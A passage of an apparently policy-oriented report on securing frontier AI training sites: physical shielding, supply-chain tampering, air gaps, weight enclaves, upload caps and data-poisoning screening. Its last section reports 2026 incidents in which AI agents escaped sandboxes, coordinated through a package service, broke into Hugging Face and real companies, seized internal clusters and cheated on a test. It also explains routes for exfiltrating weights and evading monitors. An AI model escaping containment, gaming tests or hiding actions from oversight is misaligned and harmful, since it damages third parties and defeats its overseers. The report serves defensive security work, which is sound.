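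The SCIF manual tells builders to keep openings to a minimum, to put bars or grilles on most vents larger than 96 square inches (a square about 25 centimetres across), and preferably to bring electricity in at a single point. These instructions are reasonable for an office but harder to follow for a large training cluster, which turns nearly all of its electricity into heat that has to leave through the same walls.

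Liquid cooling makes a nearly sealed hall far more practical than air cooling does, because it needs much smaller openings. By a rough calculation, removing 100 megawatts with air that warms by 10°C means moving about 8,300 cubic metres of air per second. At 5 metres per second, that requires openings totalling nearly 1,700 square metres. Water warming by the same amount could remove the heat at 2.4 cubic metres per second, through pipes with a combined cross-section of about one square metre. Metal pipes passing through a shield can still carry signals out. The manual's remedies are to ground the metal or to interrupt it with a section that doesn't conduct.

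A single entry point for electricity is easier to filter and watch, but one cut cable could then stop the whole site, which is why commercial data centres have spare connections. If the Red Zone covered only the server halls, maintenance crews could work on the substations, generators and chillers without entering the secret area, but this equipment, which keeps the cluster running, would have the weakest protection. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones, and they accept that AI data centres may need their own version of ICD 705.

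Repairs will also make rules written for small rooms hard to follow at large sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes hardware failures that happen daily and sometimes hourly at the largest sites. Technicians and replacement parts would constantly pass through the mantraps. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort, so a large site would have to employ many escorts or leave chips idle.

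### Hardware that arrives already tampered with

A spy can avoid a site's guards by altering equipment before it is delivered. Guo and Tomlinson say intense demand for AI hardware has made its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They are especially concerned about firmware, the low-level software built into components. Most servers, for example, contain a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely. An attacker who controls this processor can get around many of the operating system's defences, and malicious firmware can survive even if the system is completely reinstalled.

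Thiergart and colleagues want operators to start with their suppliers, assessing each one continuously, keeping a list of approved manufacturers and holding subcontractors to the same requirements. Operators would then inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Buying from several suppliers also helps, because an attacker would have to compromise more than one. But few firms make the most important AI components, so a buyer may have no alternative supplier and little leverage over the one it has.

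The operator would also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. Sampling is good at finding a design flaw, because every chip shares it, but poor at finding a few altered chips. If an attacker had tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the operator examined 1,000 at random, the chance of the sample including an altered chip would be about 10 per cent, and the inspector would still have to recognise the alteration.

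For this reason, the draft also relies on protection built into the chips. Each chip should:

- keep the rest of the server from reading its protected memory;
- encrypt what it sends to other chips;
- run only code that carries an approved digital signature;
- prove its identity and configuration to other machines;
- resist or detect physical tampering, possibly by erasing its secrets.

The manufacturer has to include these features before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory, so the customer must ask for them while engineers are still planning the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Thiergart and colleagues examined, fall short because their memory isolation and code checks depend on the server's central processor, and because commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

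Even a chip with all these features requires trust in its maker, because someone could install a backdoor at the factory that bypasses them all. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme to reduce that risk for its own purchases, but a private company can use it only when working on a government contract. Government help with this risk would be more useful than additional perimeter security.

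Tampering may also be hard to tell from an ordinary fault. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed its factory tests gives wrong answers without reporting an error. A chip altered by a saboteur could behave the same way. An operator who replaces faulty chips without investigating why they failed might throw away the only evidence of an attack.

### Sabotage and armed attack

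In March 2026 drones struck commercial data centres during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division confirmed direct hits on two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damage to a third in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. The strikes damaged the structures and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that two of the company's three separate zones in the UAE were significantly impaired.

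Amazon at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). More than six months later, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the data centres in the UAE and Bahrain as still offline. It is less certain whether customers permanently lost data. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) makes that claim in its headline, but its summary describes the data only as being in "serious peril".

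These sites sold general cloud computing, and none of these reports mentions anyone training a leading model there. But a training site would be just as exposed. AP points out that data centres' guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Most of the ICD 705 measures have the same limit. The damage in Bahrain also shows that an attacker can damage a site without hitting it directly, and a data centre of this size is hard to hide.

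An attacker who wants only to delay a rival can target the substations and cooling plants instead of the server hall. These often stand outside, and a cluster can't run for long if either fails. Guo and Tomlinson add that someone could shut down a data centre by attacking the computers that control its power and cooling. A company can pay for blast barriers, duplicate power lines and spare transformers, but shooting down drones is normally a job for the armed forces. The need for drone defence is therefore a better argument for military protection than the risk of burglary.

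Regular checkpoints limit the damage to a training run only if a copy survives at a second site. Each copy gives thieves another target, so the second site needs the same protection as the first.

### What existing standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) assessed how well the most widely used general security standards for data centres suit a site where a single owner trains leading models. It found many of their controls still useful but concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training.

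The standards do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and they lack a common vocabulary for events such as a stolen model or a poisoned run. They also leave a gap in network monitoring. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a network, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips, at speeds that may make inspection impossible. The standards rarely recommend adequate protection against radio emissions at unclassified sites.

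The foundation recommends adapting NIST's catalogue of security controls instead of writing a new one. Thiergart and colleagues do this, and their shielding and chip requirements fill some of the gaps. But their work is a voluntary first draft that covers only measures that take years to prepare.

NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson, whose draft was open for public comment until late September 2026, also found no established security standards specifically for AI data centres. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and focus on the computing systems. They describe supply chain threats but leave supply chain security, along with the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls and the staff, to a separate effort. A company planning a contained site in late 2026 therefore has no official American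 standard for most of the building work.

### A company that certifies its own site

ICD 705 separates the person who builds a SCIF from the person who approves it. A Site Security Manager oversees security during construction and must report violations to an Accrediting Official within three business days. The Accrediting Official reviews the design before work starts and decides whether the finished room may open. If the room can't meet a requirement, the official must ask the agency head or a delegate for a waiver and state the remaining risk.

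The SL5 draft, by contrast, lets the company accredit its own site. Accreditation by the Site Security Manager would be especially weak, because the manager who supervised the work could also approve it. A manager facing an expensive delay would have a strong incentive to decide that a thin shield or a slow guard force was good enough, and nobody outside the company would have to know. Thiergart and colleagues recognise the problem in an appendix, where they ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

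The government system isn't fully independent either, since the official may work for the agency that wants the room. But it has an outside check that the SL5 draft lacks. Intelligence agencies must accept one another's SCIFs, and a facility with a waiver for an unmet requirement loses that automatic acceptance. The Intelligence Community also requires private contractors to hold a current certificate for their alarm systems from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company.

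An AI company could adopt a similar arrangement without handing over the site. Its own manager would supervise construction, and a government official or outside auditor would have the power to refuse approval. Much of the work is easy to check, because a vetted inspector can measure the shielding, time the guards and open a few servers without seeing the weights. The supply chain would remain the hardest part to certify, since even an honest inspector may not be able to tell a tampered chip from a sound one.

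## Isolating the network: what may enter, what may leave and how fast

A thief who can reach the servers through a network doesn't have to get past the guards. The operator must therefore decide which machines inside the building may exchange data, what may come in from outside, and how quickly anything may leave. These restrictions also slow the researchers, who move code, data and results around all day.

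### An air gap around the research, an enclave around the weights

Thiergart and colleagues' design has two boundaries between the weights and the outside world. The outer boundary surrounds what they call the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and uses its protected models. This network is air-gapped, so no machine on it connects to the internet. It can cover several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, if encrypted links join them. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

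The inner boundary surrounds each Weight Enclave, which has to fit inside a single facility. Any work that reads a protected model's weights happens there, including training the model, running it, and studying the calculations inside it (mechanistic interpretability). An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and signed. The signature is a number computed from the program with a secret key. If anyone changes the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the enclave's chips will not run it.

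The rules are looser outside the enclaves, because signing every script would make research very slow. Researchers can try out code there before anyone has fully reviewed it, and they can run less dangerous models. Experiments written by AI models also run there, in closed-off environments with few privileges. Unreviewed scripts stay out of the enclaves because running them beside the weights would give every researcher, and every model that writes code, a chance to copy the weights.

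An air gap stops hackers who can get in only through a network. It doesn't stop an employee with a hidden drive, or malicious software in a file that staff bring in. It can also fail without triggering an alarm, for example if a technician plugs in a laptop that has its own mobile connection. The operator will probably discover this only by searching for unknown devices and by trying to smuggle test data out. The government security control behind this part of the draft requires such tests, at intervals the company chooses.

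### One experiment, from the desk to the enclave and back

Suppose a researcher wants to find out which parts of a protected model become active when it writes insecure code. The program has to read values inside the model, so it must run in an enclave. Under the draft's rules, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes the program at a terminal in a Red Zone and tries it on a less dangerous model outside the enclave. This can be almost as quick as ordinary research, unless the program needs a public dataset or software library that isn't on the network yet.
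2. The company tests the program, checks that it can't leak the weights, and signs it.
3. The enclave's chips check the signature and run the program. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclave, so the researcher can't run a few lines, look at the result and adjust. If the program crashes, the corrected version has to go through testing and signing again.
4. The program boils its findings down to a summary while still inside the enclave.
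5. The summary crosses the boundary at whatever speed the outbound cap allows.

The fourth step is a burden because the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. If the program recorded 10,000 internal values for each of a million tokens, at 2 bytes per value, the raw recording would take up 20 gigabytes. Sending it out at 1 megabit per second would take almost two days, whereas a 100-kilobyte table of results would take less than a second. If the table raises a new question, the researcher has to write another program and start again. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives, with physical safeguards.

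Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the delay. Most of it would probably come from repeated testing and signing. If each round took one working day, an experiment that needed ten corrections would take an extra two weeks, even if the computing took an hour. Automated tests could shorten the delay, but an attacker who fooled the tests or stole the signing key could then run almost anything alongside the weights.

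### How the outbound cap works

The cap is a hardware limit on the data that can leave an enclave each second. It is there for the day when everything else has failed and a thief, or the model itself, is already sending out the weights. The minimum time that takes is simple to calculate:

time to leave = size of the weights in bits ÷ bits allowed out per second

A model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out at 1 megabit per second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Over an ordinary 1-gigabit office connection, it would take under four and a half hours. Under the draft, each company sets its own limit, so the speeds in this table are only examples.

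| What leaves the enclave | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 2 bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| The same weights compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| Raw recording from the experiment above | 20 gigabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Written description of a training method | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

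Compression lets a thief get weights out faster, and it may be possible to compress them below 4 bits per parameter. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, though they tested this on small models and extrapolated to larger ones. An operator who wants months of protection should probably set the cap on outgoing data well below what the 4-bit figure suggests.

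A physical limit is harder to get around than one set in software, which anyone who takes control of the machine can usually change. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a cable can carry only so much data, even if someone violates the security protocols. The operator still has to make sure there is no second cable. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt's early case for such caps (2024), suggests splitting the outgoing optical fibre so that several separate devices can count the data. If their totals disagreed, staff would know that someone had tampered with a counter.

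The cap delays a theft, but 185 days isn't long for an attacker prepared to spend years. An outgoing link that runs at its limit for weeks while the enclave has little work is an obvious warning sign. A patient thief could avoid this by using, say, a tenth of the capacity, but the uncompressed weights would then take about five years to leave, and the model would probably be out of date by then. Greenblatt also suggests regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, the small units it is made of. Shuffling doesn't change what the model computes, but pieces stolen in different months would no longer fit together unless the thief could work out how to realign them.

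### When the outputs are too large for the cap

The cap makes sense only if the weights are far larger than the outputs that people need. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and accept that a company will need other controls if its models don't meet it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of leading models at hundreds of gigabytes or more, so when the assumption fails, the cause is usually too much output rather than too small a model.

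At 4 bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of ordinary output each second. That is enough for more than 5,000 people to read without a break, but machines reading the output could need much more. If 10,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens per second, their output would need 16 megabits per second, and a thief using that link could remove the uncompressed weights in under 12 days. The draft is meant for a company close to automating its own research, and such a company might run that many copies.

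The remedy is to keep most of the text inside. Models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can remove these before sending the answer. If 19 of every 20 tokens stayed inside, the 10,000 copies would need only 0.8 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the strongest model could send a brief experiment plan to weaker models outside, though they may carry it out less well. Keeping the reasoning inside also makes oversight harder, because the reasoning is some of the best evidence of what a model is trying to do, and the people or programs that check it would have to work inside the enclave too.

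The assumption is much weaker if the company sells the model to the public. A company that sold a trillion output tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes daily, twice the size of the example model's weights. Greenblatt was more hopeful about a developer's best model. He argued that a developer expecting to run a model on vastly more text than it was trained on would do better to spend the money training a stronger one. Much of the text a model handles is also input, which never has to leave, so the best model's total output might be roughly comparable in size to its weights. He admitted that this argument doesn't cover cheaper models, which companies run on far more text.

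Greenblatt also proposed a way to compress the output. A weaker model, whose loss the company could accept, would run on both sides of the boundary and predict what the strong model will write next. The enclave would then send only enough information to correct the predictions. Greenblatt thought this might reduce each token to a tenth of a bit, though he called himself "radically uncertain". If he were right, 1 megabit per second would carry 10 million tokens per second, and the operator could set a much lower cap.

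He guessed that there was about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance that the limits would be a useful line of defence. He says he isn't a security expert, and his estimates are for a model that customers use over the internet. The odds should be better for a model that stays inside the company.

### Stealing under the cap

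A thief who can't send the weights openly can hide them in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two equally good words to represent a 0 or a 1. Each answer can hold very little hidden data without reading oddly, but popular models write a great many answers. In the LessWrong discussion of Greenblatt's post, *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader calculated how long it would take to steal a 0.64-terabyte model by hiding 128 bytes in each user session. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but less than six months at a billion.

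*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to detect weights hidden in a model's output. A checker estimates how likely it is that the claimed model produced each token. Too many unlikely tokens suggest tampering, and the same calculation gives an upper limit on how much data could be hidden in the output. The method protects against someone who has taken over the software that runs the model. It does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the claimed model did produce those tokens. The cap on outbound data is less precise, but it slows exfiltration in both cases.

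A thief may not need the weights. Greenblatt concedes that hackers inside the data centre could use the model there unmonitored. They could also collect its answers to train an imitation. At 1 megabit per second, up to 2.7 billion tokens can leave the enclave each day, which is plenty for that purpose. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend, and the air gap has to keep them in.

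### Protecting the weights inside the chips

Encryption protects weights stored on a drive or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the rest of the server might then read them from memory. Confidential computing is a set of methods for preventing this by making part of the hardware inaccessible even to the server's administrator. Irregular, an AI security company, notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5 where it is available.

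In the SL5 draft, the server passes data to and from the chip but never holds readable weights. The chip receives the encrypted weights only after it proves its identity and shows that it is running approved low-level software. It then cuts off the server's access to the relevant part of its own memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation. Before restoring access, it encrypts whatever the server is allowed to collect.

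Approved programs can still leak the weights if an attacker runs them in the wrong order. A program that copies a block of memory and one that sends results to the server may each be harmless alone, but together they could send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips cannot prevent it. They suggest chips that accept operations only in an approved sequence, or larger blocks of code that the company has checked as a whole. Both would work better for a finished model, which repeats much the same calculation for every answer, than for research code that changes every week. The draft leaves open whether either is practical for training.

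Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with Irregular, sets out design principles for running a finished model in this way while protecting users' data. It doesn't show that Anthropic runs its own models this way. Such designs don't help if the company has signed a program that leaks.

### Training methods that fit in a short document

A 50-kilobyte description of a training method, about 20 pages of text, can leave in 0.4 seconds under the 1-megabit-per-second cap. A cap low enough to stop it would also block ordinary results. Most methods are never inside the enclave anyway, because researchers write their code and notes on the outer network, where the rules are deliberately loose.

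*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. For a well-equipped rival, a stolen method may be worth more than stolen weights. The rival needs chips, data and engineers to use the method, whereas it could use the weights at once, but it can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards.

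The report lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 list for weights, and six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them;
- conversations that draw secrets out of staff;
- surveillance from outside the premises;
- surveillance from inside;
- looking over someone's shoulder;
- poisoned data that makes a model collect secrets and later release them.

Amateurs can exploit several vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These ratings are based on the judgement of 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in May 2025. Most of the experts from intelligence thought expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

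They agreed much more about compartments, the report's central principle. A company divides its methods into groups and lets staff see only the groups their work requires, so that one spy or one stolen password can't reveal everything. The report describes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

| Level | How the company separates its methods |
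|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't; secure logins protect the systems, but any employee can read any method |
| ISL2 | By custom, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | Each compartment has a codeword and a list of members, and the system logs every transfer |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system blocks unauthorised copies |
| ISL5 | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and data moves between isolated networks on physical media under a two-person rule |

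The report uses an imaginary company to show how this changes daily work. One team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing. A researcher on the team that chooses training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, the recipe team's leader gives her a summary instead. At ISL3, a member of the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, where the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

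A spy who took over the researcher's account at ISL3 would get only the summary. But the researcher might have spotted an improvement if she had seen the recipe, and the report acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues keep the outer network loose so that research can move quickly, but strict compartments would have to divide that network. The report also warns that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal one compartment's secrets to another, so the company would have to restrict what each copy of a model can read.

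Leaks of this kind often leave no trace. The best countermeasure in the report is to give each group a slightly different version of a sensitive document. If one version turns up outside, the company knows which group it came from, but by then the method has already leaked. A company may reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its methods, and the report allows for this.

### Letting data in without letting attacks in

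Training needs enormous amounts of text, code and images, most of it from outside. Since far more data has to enter than leave, the operator can use equipment that physically passes data in only one direction. This prevents data from leaving by the incoming route, but the data that enters may still be harmful. An attacker might use data poisoning, such as publishing web pages that cause a model trained on them to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. Other harmful inputs target a finished model and cause it to ignore its instructions or approve dangerous code.

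Thiergart and colleagues treat all of these as malicious software. Outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where automated detectors examine it. Data that passes can enter, while anything suspicious stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it. The rule covers everything a model might read, including audio and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for training data and for code that runs the facility.

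People can check only a tiny part of the training data. One person reading at an ordinary pace, without sleep, would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Even the quarantined documents could be too many to review in full. If the detectors flagged one in 10,000 of 10 billion documents, reviewers would face a million. The draft therefore allows them to examine a sample, as long as it is large enough to show whether the detectors work.

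The detectors are the weak point. The draft says that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the only kind SL5 is designed to stop. It requires companies to fund research on better detection but doesn't promise that the research will succeed. In the meantime, the staging area will stop crude attacks and known tricks and give staff a single place to look for attacks, but it will probably let a well-designed poisoning attack through.

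Such a failure may stay hidden until the attacker's phrase appears in the model's input, perhaps months after training. The draft calls for companies to record which version of the detectors screened each piece of data, so they can rescan old data when the detectors improve. Rescanning could reveal the attack, but it would not repair a model already trained on the data. The company might have to retrain the model.

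### What developers have in place

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, in place since 2025, depend on its network controls, so they should slow a thief who has broken into a server, but perhaps not one who has also taken over the network equipment. The company may be working on tighter limits. Rinberg and four co-authors took up Greenblatt's idea two years after he published it, and the SL5 draft lists one of the co-authors, Keri Warr, as an Anthropic employee.

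Companies' published safety policies reveal little more. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores cover much more than network security, and a company may do more than it promises in writing, so a low score isn't evidence that its networks are weak. But outsiders can't rely on the policies to learn how well a company has isolated its weights.

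A developer that sells its models online could still keep its newest model behind an air gap while only its own researchers used it, then move it to ordinary servers when sales began. After the move, the weights would be only as secure as those servers.

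## Testing whether the model stays inside: the escapes of 2026 and the limits of containment

A network designed to stop thieves from stealing a model must also stop the model from getting out. In 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from environments that their developers believed were closed, and some of them broke into other organisations' computers. These environments were sandboxes without an air gap. The models were working as agents, using software that let them carry out long tasks step by step with tools such as a command line.

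### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes in this case had no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal service that stored software packages and could go online to fetch new ones. OpenAI (2026) called this setup "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident on 21 July.

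OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file, left a note on the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way through the service to the internet, partly by using information from the board.

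OpenAI's staff saw signs of this three times before the break-in:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the later incident did not know how much this mattered.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the board and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
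- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed two days later.

On 8 July agents got out again through other flaws in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in it only on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity on its own systems. The alert came 54 days after agents first got online through the package service. By 20 July agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging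 Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the correct answer, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

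OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It has programs that monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but it made the estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

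### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The review began on 23 July and within a day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three break-ins occurred in six of those runs, the earliest in April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

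These models could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, the AI security company. In each test, a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information, and was told that it had no internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a live database. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

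In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, that the review had missed and staff found only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The assessment also withdrew part of Anthropic's July explanation, which was that the models treated real systems as targets because they believed everything was a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from various points in its transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed its behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. An operator therefore can't count on a model to notice that the boundary is missing and hold back.

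### The training run of 20 September

By September OpenAI had replaced live internet access in its most advanced training runs with stored copies of web pages. On 20 September a model in training got out through a misconfigured network service and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI caught this escape much faster than the one in the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart of training to 1 October, so the pause must have begun on or about the day of the escape. The damage was also far smaller. But OpenAI had already tightened this environment because of Hugging Face, and a configuration error still let the model escape.

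### What an air gap would have changed

| Incident | Why a connection existed | What an air gap would have stopped | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Agents needed software packages | All internet access, including the attack on Hugging Face | The message board and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster |
| Anthropic, found in July and August | Two companies misunderstood each other | All four cases | Models still willing to attack whatever they could reach |
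| OpenAI, 20 September | A configuration error on a network that still had outside links | The contact with the chatbot | Any attack on systems inside |

Staff at an air-gapped site could still supply software packages by bringing copies in and putting them on an internal store that could not fetch more. An agent that needed a missing package would have to wait or do without, which is slower but leaves no path out through the store.

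The attack on OpenAI's own cluster is more worrying for a contained facility, because everything valuable is on the same side of the gap as the agents. Under the SL5 draft, agents that took over a package store outside the Weight Enclave would still have to cross the enclave's own boundary to reach the weights. The events of July are a good reason to have that second boundary.

Security consultants immediately concluded that frontier AI testing needs stronger isolation. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture, who thinks air gaps are no longer optional for such tests. Sidhu and the others quoted work for firms that sell security products or services, but they are right about these cases.

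People who have worked at OpenAI point to the practical difficulties of training models offline. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote in September that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

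The encrypted links between sites in the SL5 draft partly address Adler's first point. His second is harder to address. OpenAI said in August that its stricter standards had already caused great cost and delay, and those standards fell well short of an air gap. If a company adopted an air gap while its competitors stayed connected, it would face even greater cost and delay and would fall behind.

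### OpenAI's offline training environment

On 23 October, OpenAI described its new arrangements in a statement that called the environment an "offline world". ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the statement. The company saved and indexed a large collection of web pages, and models learn to browse, search and use applications on these copies. The models still have browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI intends to keep the live internet out of this training until it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

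Several layers of isolation surround the stored web. OpenAI's August report sets out the plan for high-risk work:

- Code that a model writes runs on a virtual machine, which separates it from the physical server underneath.
- One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and an independent set surrounds the whole cluster, so a flaw in one should leave the other standing.
- The firewall rules are out of the model's reach, so a model that takes over its sandbox cannot rewrite them.
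- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services such as the package store, which had been the way out in July.

This is still weaker than an air gap, because the August plan let research clusters contact a short list of approved destinations. Business Standard reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept some connections for collecting measurements, keeping logs and checking logins. These connections all have ordinary purposes, as the package store did.

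During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack these defences, using its models with the strongest hacking skills. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one of the remaining services. Some were previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and others were mistakes in OpenAI's configuration. Agents used them to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to pass messages between supposedly separate machines through the hardware they shared. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network and resumed training on 1 October. It has reserved computing power to continue such attacks and now includes the results in its safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a training run or test is safe enough to go ahead.

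One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was dangerous, but that no new version had come out. Anyone who copies outside software into an isolated network will copy errors like this too, and will probably install the fixes later than everyone else.

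Practising only on stored copies of the web may also give a model more reason to mistake the live web for a simulation when it is first connected. Mythos 5 made that mistake about the real internet in its written reasoning. OpenAI should test for it before connecting a model trained on copies.

### What an attack test can show

Attackers who get through a boundary prove that it has a hole, but if they fail, they show only that they did not find one in that boundary in the time they had.

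OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would catch, and the second possibility is reassuring only if the monitors work. On 22 October METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

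A test can also miss an escape because escapes are rare. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a developer that tried 10,000 of them would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a single break-in:

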